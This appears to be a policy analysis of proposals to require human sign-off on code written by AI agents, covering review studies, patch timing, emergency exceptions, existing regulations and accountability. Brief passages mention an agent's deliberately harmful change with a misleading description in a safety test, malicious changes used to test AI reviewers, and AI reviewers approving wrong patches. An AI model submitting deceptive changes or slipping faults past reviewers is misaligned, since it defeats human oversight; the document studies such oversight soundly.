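The most data comes from Meta, where an automated system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000 (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Much of that gap probably comes from selection, because a model first scores most changes for risk and the system handles only the safer ones. Adams and colleagues say the model can, for example, catch 60%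 of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes. At that setting, the unflagged changes would cause incidents at about one-thirteenth the rate of the flagged ones before any review.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random. They also report in an ambiguous footnote that experts examined the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". If this means that no reviewer could have caught them, it is important evidence against sign-off, but Adams and colleagues don't explain how the experts reached that judgment.

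### What code reviewers usually find

Doubts about whether code review catches defects predate AI agents. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird found that developers at Microsoft said they reviewed code mainly to find defects but commented more often on improving or understanding the code. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, also at Microsoft, reported that about 15% of the comments examined pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain.

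The proportions are similar in other research. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 23% of the problems reviewers found affected how the program worked. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites another in which 15% of the changes made after review affected how the program worked.

These figures describe what reviewers commented on and don't include the faults they missed, so they aren't detection rates, although opponents of sign-off sometimes treat them that way. A review that produces twenty comments is worthwhile if three of them prevent outages.

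The research on outside approval gives less support to a sign-off law. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported surveys of organizations using DevOps, in which the same teams build and run software. Teams that needed approval from a manager or a change board released software more slowly, and their releases were no more stable. *Accelerate* recommends review by colleagues on the team instead. These are correlations, and a company may set up a board because its systems already fail often. Still, a certified approver from outside the team would be more like a change board than a colleague who knows the code.

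### Experiments on reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, either by accepting its mistakes or by overlooking problems it didn't mention. A person approving an agent's code may place too much trust in the agent's confident description of its change, and in a second agent's review if there was one. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that links a small change to the wrong issue. If the change's author accepts the link without checking, later stages may summarize the change wrongly and pick a reviewer with the wrong expertise.

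To measure what reviewers catch, Tufano and colleagues planted 48 problems, from poor documentation to logic errors, in 12 small programs. Twenty-nine developers carried out 72 reviews, some unaided and some starting from a review by ChatGPT. For others, the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted problem and presented it as AI-generated.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They found more minor problems than unaided reviewers but no more serious ones. Whether they started from ChatGPT's review or a complete list of issues, developers mostly looked at the code already flagged and searched little elsewhere. Even the complete list didn't save them time, because they had to check each item. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) likewise expect that combining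 manual and automated review wouldn't save time, since people would have to validate the tool's findings as well as inspect the code.

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 in that experiment, and current models should find more serious faults. But a better AI reviewer wouldn't necessarily make the human reviewer more useful, because people who look only at the code the AI flagged will seldom find what it missed.

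*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as the work of a person or an AI had no statistically supported effect. Reviewers who know that an AI wrote the code may therefore be no better at rejecting its mistakes than reviewers who think a person wrote it.

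Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed short Python files, some of which had passages labelled as AI-written. People had written all of the code. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex, but they didn't scan them more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but didn't record who found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped participants find faults.

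Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. The two studies may cover different kinds of projects, but a law shouldn't rely on the caution that people report in surveys.

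Automated reviewers also miss a great deal. Shen, Zhang and Wang (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, 2026) gave three recent Claude models 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but 55 were wrong according to the researchers' corrected labels. Even at their best settings, the models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Some of the labels are debatable, because for 32 of the 55 the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Two of the researchers also work for a company with its own AI review gate. The study didn't give the same patches to people, and it's quite possible that they would have done worse, although Monperrus concedes that an unsure person will usually say so while an AI may silently approve.

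### Green's argument about human oversight

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, makes a broader case against relying on human approval in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that assign a person to check software used in government decisions, such as risk scores in criminal courts. He argues that people often can't do what these policies expect because they defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and struggle to judge how reliable the system is. The requirement can then make a faulty system look safe enough to use.

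Green would require an agency that wanted to rely on human oversight to first show evidence that people could perform it in that setting, and would give the public a chance to review the decision. Applied to software, this would mean testing whether reviewers catch harmful changes before the law requires their approval.

Green's argument doesn't fully apply to code review, because a code reviewer has advantages over a judge looking at a risk score. The reviewer can run the program, write a test, or ask for a smaller change, and often learns within minutes whether a suspicion was right, while a judge may never learn whether a defendant would have reoffended. But these advantages help only if the reviewer uses them, and someone who approves a pull request in two minutes is much more like the people Green describes.

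### When review is likely to work

*Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance* reports an experiment with 50 participants in which reviewers were more effective when the change was smaller. This fits the finding that people accept more bad revisions in complex code. Intercom does not let its agent approve large changes. The same rule is therefore sensible for human reviewers, as long as the company also checks the combined effect of a series of small changes.

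Proper reviews probably also take longer than the ten minutes assumed in the earlier estimates. Tufano and colleagues recorded over 50 hours of work for their 72 reviews, or about 40 minutes each, on programs averaging 250 lines. Their participants reviewed whole programs they had never seen, so a typical pull request should take less time. But if a proper review took 40 minutes, Anthropic would have needed 2,500 full-time reviewers for the changes it merged each day in September, instead of the 625 needed at ten minutes per review.

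Passing tests are weak evidence that a change is correct unless the tests are good. Shen and colleagues cite research on 30 leading agents in which almost 20% of the patches that had passed the standard tests failed stronger ones. A reviewer who only confirmed that the standard tests had passed would have approved all of those patches. The risk is greater if the agent wrote the tests, because a misunderstanding in its code can reappear in its tests.

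Independent tests need someone who knows what the software is supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code with planted bugs. One bug made aircraft maintenance due only when a plane had passed both its hour and cycle limits, although passing either should have been enough. Nothing in the code reveals the mistake. The reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the planted bugs, depending on the model and on how obscure the rule was. The experiments were tiny, with five functions each, but they suggest that an aviation engineer who wrote down the maintenance rule could contribute more than a certified programmer who didn't know it.

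Finally, a reviewer needs the authority to refuse. The maintainer in AISI's test owed the agent nothing and could decline its code, but an employee who refuses may be holding up a colleague's release while a manager asks when it will be ready. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, fewer than half of the practitioners said they would block an AI-written change they still had doubts about. A sign-off rule could help by protecting reviewers who refuse and by allowing only a second qualified reviewer, not the author's manager, to overturn a refusal.

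### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared human, automated and combined review of AI-written code using planted faults and random assignment. Researchers could run one by taking real pull requests from AI agents, adding serious faults to some of them in a test copy, and randomly assigning each to one kind of review.

| Kind of review | What it would help to settle |
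|---|---|
| Automated tests only | How much any reviewer adds |
| A person without AI help | Whether a basic sign-off rule catches serious faults |
| AI reviewers only | Whether companies could safely drop the person |
| AI reviewers, then a person who sees their findings | Whether the person finds anything the AI missed |
| A person, then AI reviewers | Whether judging the code first reduces automation bias |

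The faults should resemble the harm a law is meant to prevent, such as a login check that accepts a password without the code. Some should be real mistakes by agents, because faults that people invent may be easier to spot. Others should be deliberate and come with a misleading description, like the change in AISI's test. Most of the pull requests should contain no planted fault, since reviewers who expect one every time will search harder than usual.

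The researchers would count the serious faults each kind of review caught, the sound changes it wrongly rejected, and the time it took. Planting faults avoids Vercel's problem with rare reverts. Telling a 50% detection rate from a 60% one would take about 390 faulty changes in each group. If one change in ten were faulty, each group would need about 3,900 reviews. The three groups with human reviewers would then need about 2,000 hours of their time at ten minutes a review, or 7,800 hours at 40 minutes. That is one to four years of one person's work, which a large AI developer or a government could easily fund.

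Anthropic could run a smaller version almost immediately by showing its engineers the malicious changes its security team already uses to test AI reviewers.

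## What sign-off costs when a security fix is urgent

A reviewer might take 10 to 40 minutes to read a change, but the wait for a reviewer can be much longer. At Vercel, it averaged 29 hours under mandatory review. A wait that long is only annoying for a new page layout, but it gives attackers another 29 hours to break in if the change fixes a flaw they already know how to use.

### The race after a flaw becomes known

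When someone reports a flaw in a widely used program, its developer writes and tests a fix, called a patch, then releases it, usually with a public notice. Each customer then has to install the new version. Sometimes attackers are already using the flaw before it is disclosed, which makes it a zero-day. If they aren't, they can still work out what was wrong by comparing the old and new versions once the patch is out.

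AI could help attackers compare patched and unpatched software faster. The benchmark *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build a working attack when given a flawed program and its patched version, but no source code or description of the flaw. If agents can do this reliably, attackers will need less time and expertise to exploit the flaw that a new patch fixes. AISI notes that defenders have some time to prepare because the most capable closed models are ahead of those that anyone can download and run without safeguards.

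A company can more easily fix a flaw in its own website before attackers exploit it, since no customer has to install anything. An open-source project may find this harder. Its pull requests are usually public, so a patch waiting for approval can show attackers where the flaw is.

Four sets of figures show attackers starting to use software flaws sooner than before, though they measure different intervals. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes an average in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier values. The other figures come from *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act; Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*; and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* by Garrity (2026), who works for the security data company VulnCheck. A negative number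 means that attackers started before the patch came out.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: average time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025, estimated) |
| *Certifying Ghosts*: median time from disclosure to first exploit | 771 days (2018) | 0 days (2025–2026) |
| Rapid7: median time until CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Garrity: median time from publication until VulnCheck lists it | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |

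These dates are less reliable than they look. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For about two-thirds, the earliest date available was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, so attackers may have started months or years earlier. After excluding bulk listings and cases where they couldn't tell which date came first, they found 59 flaws where evidence of exploitation came before evidence of a patch. The median gap was 7.6 days.

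The averages also cover only flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws to its catalogue in the first half of 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the flaws published in that period. Attackers exploited roughly 200 new flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in earlier periods, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. AI doesn't explain most of the long-term acceleration in exploitation. *Certifying Ghosts* finds that most of it happened between 2018 and 2023, before AI agents were in general use.

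A sign-off law would therefore have to deal with a few extremely urgent fixes and many more that could wait a day with little risk.

### How fast AI finds and repairs flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched 54 million lines of code for 63 planted flaws without human help. The systems found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them.

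The 45 minutes didn't include time for approval. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes an AI repair system, notes that the organizers checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest. A patch could block the demonstrated attack and pass the tests but still be wrong.

Google's CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws, also relied on human review. It contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, according to TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*. Google DeepMind (2025) said in October that its researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. Project maintainers outside Google then had to check and accept each patch. But 72 fixes in six months is fewer than three a week, which is a light load for reviewers.

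A much larger test began in April 2026, when Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave large American organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 participants with Chinese companies, which Anthropic bars from using its models. Relative to those companies, the participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 a month per participant.

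The extra work didn't visibly slow repairs. Mosk looked at flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to vendors. The participants fixed these about as quickly as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure also fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. Some of the difference may have other causes, because Anthropic chose the participants, and the Chinese companies were smaller and followed different disclosure rules.

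There may still be a bottleneck among undisclosed flaws. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Garrity, who is more sceptical, could trace only 126 published flaws to the 23,019 findings Anthropic claimed. A finding isn't necessarily a confirmed flaw, so false alarms and duplicates may account for part of the gap. People still have to sort them out, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that backlogs have forced some reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

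### Where the delay comes from

AI can now find a flaw and draft a patch in less than a working day, but software vendors often take months to release one. Before the Glasswing participants got access to Mythos, they fixed only 28% of the flaws in Mosk's Zero Day Initiative sample within 90 days.

Installing fixes is also slow. Verizon's annual report on data breaches put the median time for full patching at 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to SecurityWeek. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a shorter median of nine days from detection to closure, probably because that figure counts each instance of a flaw separately. Even so, 35% of the instances were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw as exploited. An official at ARPA-H, a US health research agency, said patching a flaw takes 491 days on average in health care, compared with 60 to 90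 days in other sectors (Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*).

Approval accounts for some of this time, but none of these figures measures it separately. Abbasi says approval gates limit speed, as do the work of sorting flaws and the fixed periods in which companies allow changes. Abbasi's company, Qualys, has an interest in automated patching and therefore a reason to emphasize human delay. As a rough guide, a 29-hour wait like Vercel's would be about 3% of 43 days.

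Approval is therefore unlikely to be the main delay when a company has to install someone else's patch on thousands of machines. It could easily be the main delay at a company that fixes its own service and deploys automatically, as Bashi AI does, because approval may be the only step left once the tests have passed. A sign-off rule would cause the largest proportional delay at the companies that otherwise deploy fixes fastest.

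Government deadlines leave some room for approval. In June, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to rank flaws by risk, warning that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. An agency has three days to fix a flaw if the affected system is exposed to the public and attackers are already exploiting the flaw, can automate the attack, and can use it to take control of the system. The agency must also check whether attackers got in before the patch. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. FedRAMP (2026), which vets cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December.

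A two-hour approval would use less than 3% of a three-day deadline. Tod Beardsley, a former CISA official, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the deadline, but he was talking about the whole patching process, of which approval is a small part.

### CrowdStrike's July 2024 update

A rushed security update can also do more damage than the attack it is meant to stop. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file was meant to help Falcon recognize recently observed attack techniques, so CrowdStrike sent it through a fast channel without a staged release.

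CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published the following month, found that the new file relied on 21 input values but Falcon's code supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automated checker had passed the file because the checker also had a bug.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million machines by then. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff often had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike said more than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online. Airlines had cancelled thousands of flights, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

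There is no sign that an AI system wrote the file, but companies might want AI agents to make this kind of quick defensive change. Human approval might not have stopped the file, because a reviewer would have seen a small file that had passed its checks and could have found the fault only by comparing it with Falcon's own code.

Staged release would probably have worked much better, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the fault in advance. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines it affected, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release. It already released Falcon's main software in stages, and after the outage it began doing the same with these files and gave customers more control over when they received them.

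While an urgent fix runs on only the first machines, staging leaves all the others unprotected, so an hour's trial delays most customers as much as an hour's wait for approval. Staging also catches only faults that show up quickly, so a faulty login check that causes no crashes could pass through every stage.

### When approval is worth the delay

A simple model can compare the harm that approval prevents with the risk it adds. Approval pays when:

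p × c × B > (1 − e^(−λd)) × L

- p is the chance that the fix is bad.
- c is the share of bad fixes that the reviewer catches.
- B is the cost of a bad fix that goes live.
- λ is the hourly rate at which attackers succeed in exploiting the flaw.
- d is the delay that approval adds, in hours.
- L is the loss from a breach.

The left side is the average damage that approval prevents. On the right, 1 − e^(−λd) is the chance that attackers succeed at least once during the delay, assuming the rate λ stays constant.

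Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of fixes are bad, reviewers catch half of those, a bad fix costs $2 million, the hourly exploitation rate is 0.01, and a breach costs $5 million. Approval then prevents an average of $20,000 in damage per fix. A two-hour delay carries a 1.98% chance of a breach and costs about $99,000 on average, while a 15-minute delay costs about $12,500. Approval is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than about 24 minutes.

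| Change to one input | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| None | 24 minutes |
| Reviewers catch 10% of bad fixes, not 50% | 5 minutes |
| 10% of fixes are bad, not 2% | 2 hours |
| A bad fix costs $20 million, not $2 million | 4 hours |
| A breach costs $50 million, not $5 million | 2.4 minutes |
| The exploitation rate is 0.001, not 0.01 | 4 hours |
| The exploitation rate is 0.00002, not 0.01 | 8 days |

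For short delays, the break-even delay is roughly (p × c × B) / (λ × L). Doubling any of the first three inputs roughly doubles it, and doubling either of the other two roughly halves it. The exploitation rate matters most in practice because it varies so much from one flaw to another. A rate of 0.01 means about a 21% chance of a breach within a day, which might be realistic for an exposed system that attackers are targeting.

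The rate for an ordinary flaw is far lower. Before Project Glasswing, attackers exploited 1.4% of the participants' flaws within a month of disclosure, or about 0.00002 an hour if spread evenly over the month. That figure includes exploitation anywhere in the world, so the risk to any one company is lower still. With this rate and the other invented inputs, approval would be worthwhile even if it took eight days. A law that exempted every security fix from approval would therefore remove a useful check in many cases where the company had plenty of time.

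The delay in the formula is only the extra time that approval adds. If a person can read the fix while the tests run, approval may add a few minutes or nothing. The formula leaves out the reviewer's wages and the possibility that a fix doesn't close the hole. Some AI-written patches pass the standard tests and are still wrong, and a company that installed one might stop looking for attackers while they could still get in.

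### Exceptions for emergencies

A sign-off law could keep approval quick by requiring companies to have an approver on call. Someone who answers within 15 minutes would meet the 24-minute break-even point in the example, if the review were short. But having someone awake and on duty at all hours takes at least five people working 40 hours a week. Bashi AI had three engineers, so they would have had to take turns being woken up.

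Companies could abuse this exception by giving the job of approving fixes to whoever is cheapest, or to someone so tired that they approve every fix. If the person on call caught 25% of bad fixes instead of 50%, approval would prevent $10,000 of damage on average, less than the $12,500 cost of a 15-minute wait. The law could limit the abuse by requiring an approver who knows the service and took no part in instructing the agent. A second person could review overnight approvals the next working day.

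Another exception would let people approve certain defensive actions in advance. An agent could then roll back a release, revoke a stolen credential, block an attacker's address or switch off an exposed feature within seconds, giving people time to check the permanent fix. If switching off a feature cut the exploitation rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the company could justify waiting four hours for approval instead of 24 minutes.

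The obvious abuse is to call ordinary changes "defensive." The permitted actions can also cause harm. A rollback can restore an old version with a known flaw, and an attacker could set off false alarms so that the agent locks out the company's own staff. At the healthcare practice that Ferris and Bonilla studied, a monitor caused disruption by repeatedly repairing work that wasn't broken.

The law should therefore require an exact list of the actions an AI system may take without sign-off, and their targets. The list should exclude new code and data deletion. The law could allow rollback only to a version that a person had approved and that had no known serious flaw, and require a person to step in after, say, three automatic actions in an hour. Under these rules, Anthropic's incident agent could have rolled back a faulty release but could not have asked a second Claude to push a new fix.

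The broadest exception is to let agents release new code as an emergency change, which people review afterward. This may be the only good choice when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, no temporary block works and nobody is available to approve the fix. It is also the riskiest, because nobody reads the code before its release and it could cause an outage before the review.

An engineer with a deadline has an incentive to call a change an emergency. To limit this, the law could require an outside trigger before a change can skip sign-off, such as CISA listing the flaw as exploited. But listings can come long after the first attacks, so the law should also accept recorded evidence of an attack on the company's own systems, which auditors could check later. The exemption should exclude irreversible changes and, given the outages caused by CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, require staged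 release wherever the company can manage it.

The law would also have to specify what happens if nobody reviews the fix on time. Automatically reversing the fix would reopen the security hole. It would be safer to leave it in place and stop the company's agents from deploying anything else until a person has reviewed the fix.

Lawmakers could combine the three exceptions. An agent would take the pre-approved defensive actions at once and page the approver on call. It could release new code without approval only if nobody answered within a set time. The company would have to report every unanswered page, since otherwise it could get around the rule by putting nobody on call.

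## Who is accountable when a human signs

When an on-call engineer approves a fix at 3 a.m., the company gets a record with the engineer's name and the time. Separate evidence is needed for each of the other things a reader might later infer from that record: that the engineer saw the change, understood it, had the authority to accept it, or will answer for the harm if it goes wrong.

| What a signature might establish | Evidence that would support it |
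|---|---|
| The person saw the change | A login only that person can use, and a log showing that they opened the final version |
| The person understood it | An explanation in their own words, or a good record of catching planted faults |
| The person had authority to accept it | A written delegation, and earlier refusals that managers respected |
| The person will answer for the harm | A law, contract or professional rule that attaches a penalty to the signature |

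An ordinary approval record shows at most that someone saw the change. If an agent can use the engineer's account, the record doesn't show that any person saw it. At Bashi AI, an approving engineer hadn't necessarily read all the code, so an approval was reasonable evidence that someone with authority had approved the change but poor evidence that they understood it.

A reviewer's understanding is hard to document. A company could log how long reviewers spend on each change, but Khojah and colleagues found that more time doesn't always mean a more thorough reading. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) describes a more informative signature at a large software organization where an agent drafts design documents. Before signing, reviewers check component names against a shared catalogue, assess the reasons for each design decision, and add references the agent couldn't reach. Eleven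 of the 13 practitioners interviewed rejected agent output that nobody had reviewed, though one warned that polished drafts might tempt reviewers to skip the work. A sign-off law for code could likewise list the checks that a signature confirms.

### What existing rules require

Several existing rules already require companies to approve software changes, whoever wrote them. They mostly don't specify that the approver must be a person.

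SOC 2 is a type of audit report that software companies use to reassure customers. Usually customers, rather than the law, demand it. Auditors apply the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), published by the AICPA, the main US accountants' body. Criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorize, test, approve and implement changes to its software, data and infrastructure in line with its objectives. The supporting point on approval, reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, requires only that "a process is in place" to approve changes before implementation. An AI reviewer could probably satisfy that if the auditor accepted the company's process. The AICPA revised the supporting points in 2022 but left the criterion unchanged.

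Card companies impose PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard, by contract. It allows manual code review, automated review, or both. If a company reviews code manually before release, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must also approve the change, according to WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* interprets "management" as someone formally accountable for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. A company that reviews code manually therefore faces stricter rules about who reviews and approves changes than one that automates its reviews.

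A separate requirement, 6.5.1, calls for documented approval of every production change by "authorized parties", but does not specify that they must be human. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, says in its *AI Principles* guidance that AI systems may create, test and deploy software, but that a person should always be responsible for overseeing the process and companies should not automate the whole pipeline. A company could meet that guidance by having a person oversee the pipeline without approving any individual change.

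The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which remains in force, sets out its detailed standards. Article 17 of the regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 17*, covers all changes to software, systems and security settings. It requires the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them, so an AI agent that approved its own change would break the rule. It is less clear whether a separate AI reviewer could count as an independent function, because the article doesn't expressly require a person. Firms may also approve emergency changes after implementing them. DORA makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk, so people would still be accountable for decisions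 they left to software.

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The Act doesn't mention code review, but auditors commonly test how a company controls changes to the programs that produce its accounts. These controls would cover an AI agent's edit to a billing system but probably not its edit to a help page. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls. The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly certify a non-compliant financial report, with up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the offence is wilful. The executives sign for the report and the system of controls, and don't claim to have read the code.

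Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act generally does not require them to intervene before the system acts.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Before an organization acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Requiring two separate reviews of code changes would double the reviewing work but could catch more harmful changes. If each reviewer caught half of them and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch three-quarters.

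Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

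According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an AI agent will typically count as an AI system, but a general coding agent isn't on the Act's high-risk list. Even an agent that maintains software for a power grid may not be on the list. According to the July amendments, a system is a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, which excludes systems meant solely for automation or efficiency.

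| Rule | Must a person approve each change? | Would it cover an AI coding agent's change? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | Not expressly | Yes, in systems within the audit |
| PCI DSS | Yes, if the company reviews code manually | Yes, in payment-card systems |
| DORA, Article 17 | Not expressly, but the approving function must be independent | Yes, at most EU financial firms |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Not expressly | Yes, if it affects financial reporting |
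| AI Act, Article 14 | No | Usually not |

A sign-off law would mostly add the requirement that the approver be human for a bank or card processor. It would change much more for a company outside finance whose releases no auditor checks.

### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Open-source projects have been quicker than legislators to write rules about human involvement in AI-written code. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,000 of the most popular active projects on GitHub and found 118 with a policy on AI contributions. Of these, 92 allowed them and 26 discouraged them. Sixty required contributors to disclose AI use, and 88 required a human in the loop.

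The main reason for these policies was to keep contributors responsible for what they submit, which means reading it, understanding it and being able to explain it. The maintainers of Selenium, a tool for testing websites, tell people who use AI that they are still the author. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, turn away anyone who can't explain a change without help from AI. Some projects also want to keep out agents working alone. The company Astral bans them because so much other software depends on its tools. Many projects complain in their policies about "AI slop", low-quality code that takes maintainers longer to review than contributors take to generate.

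These policies are evidence that experienced maintainers value human responsibility, though only about one project in eight had one. They apply to contributors, who promise to understand the code before submitting it, whereas most sign-off proposals would bind whoever accepts it. Astral's policy makes contributors responsible for the code they publish and the company responsible for the code it merges and releases. Contributors also face few consequences. A project may reject their code or ban them, but open-source licences usually disclaim liability for damage.

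### The case for naming one person

On 2 November 2026, Poultney (2026) reported that four leading UK regulators had said organizations that deploy AI agents remain responsible for their use. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) quotes what appears to be the same statement, that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The regulators were discussing personal agents that shop or deal with businesses for consumers, but they based their position on existing law, so the principle should also hold for an agent that edits a shop's payment code.

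Holding a company responsible doesn't settle who inside it had the job of stopping a bad change. If five people each assume someone else checked, the company can be fully liable and still have no effective review. A named approver has a reason to read the code, and investigators know whom to ask. Having to sign can also give an employee some leverage to delay a change, because "I have to sign this" is a better argument than a general worry about quality.

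The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already expects firms to know who is accountable for their AI systems and holds senior managers personally responsible, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* adds that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the AI.

British regulators have penalized an individual over a software change. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage the outsourcing of the project. Supporters of named accountability can fairly cite this case, but Abarca was a senior executive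 with authority over the project and its suppliers, which is much more control than an engineer who approves pull requests has.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of AI, described the danger of blaming that engineer in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where confusing instruments misled the plant's operators, and the crash of Air France flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

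For example, in 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticized Uber's safety practices, and the company had disabled the car maker's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving.

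Mandatory sign-off could put many engineers in a similar position. An engineer who spent two minutes on each change would review about 240 a day. If one change in a thousand were harmful and the engineer caught half of those, they would still sign a harmful change about every eight working days. If the law punished whoever signed, sensible people would refuse the job, and those who took it would be blamed for the results of a workload that someone else had set.

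If a company has people approve every change, an investigator who started from the signature would always find someone to blame, even if that person could not have spotted the fault.

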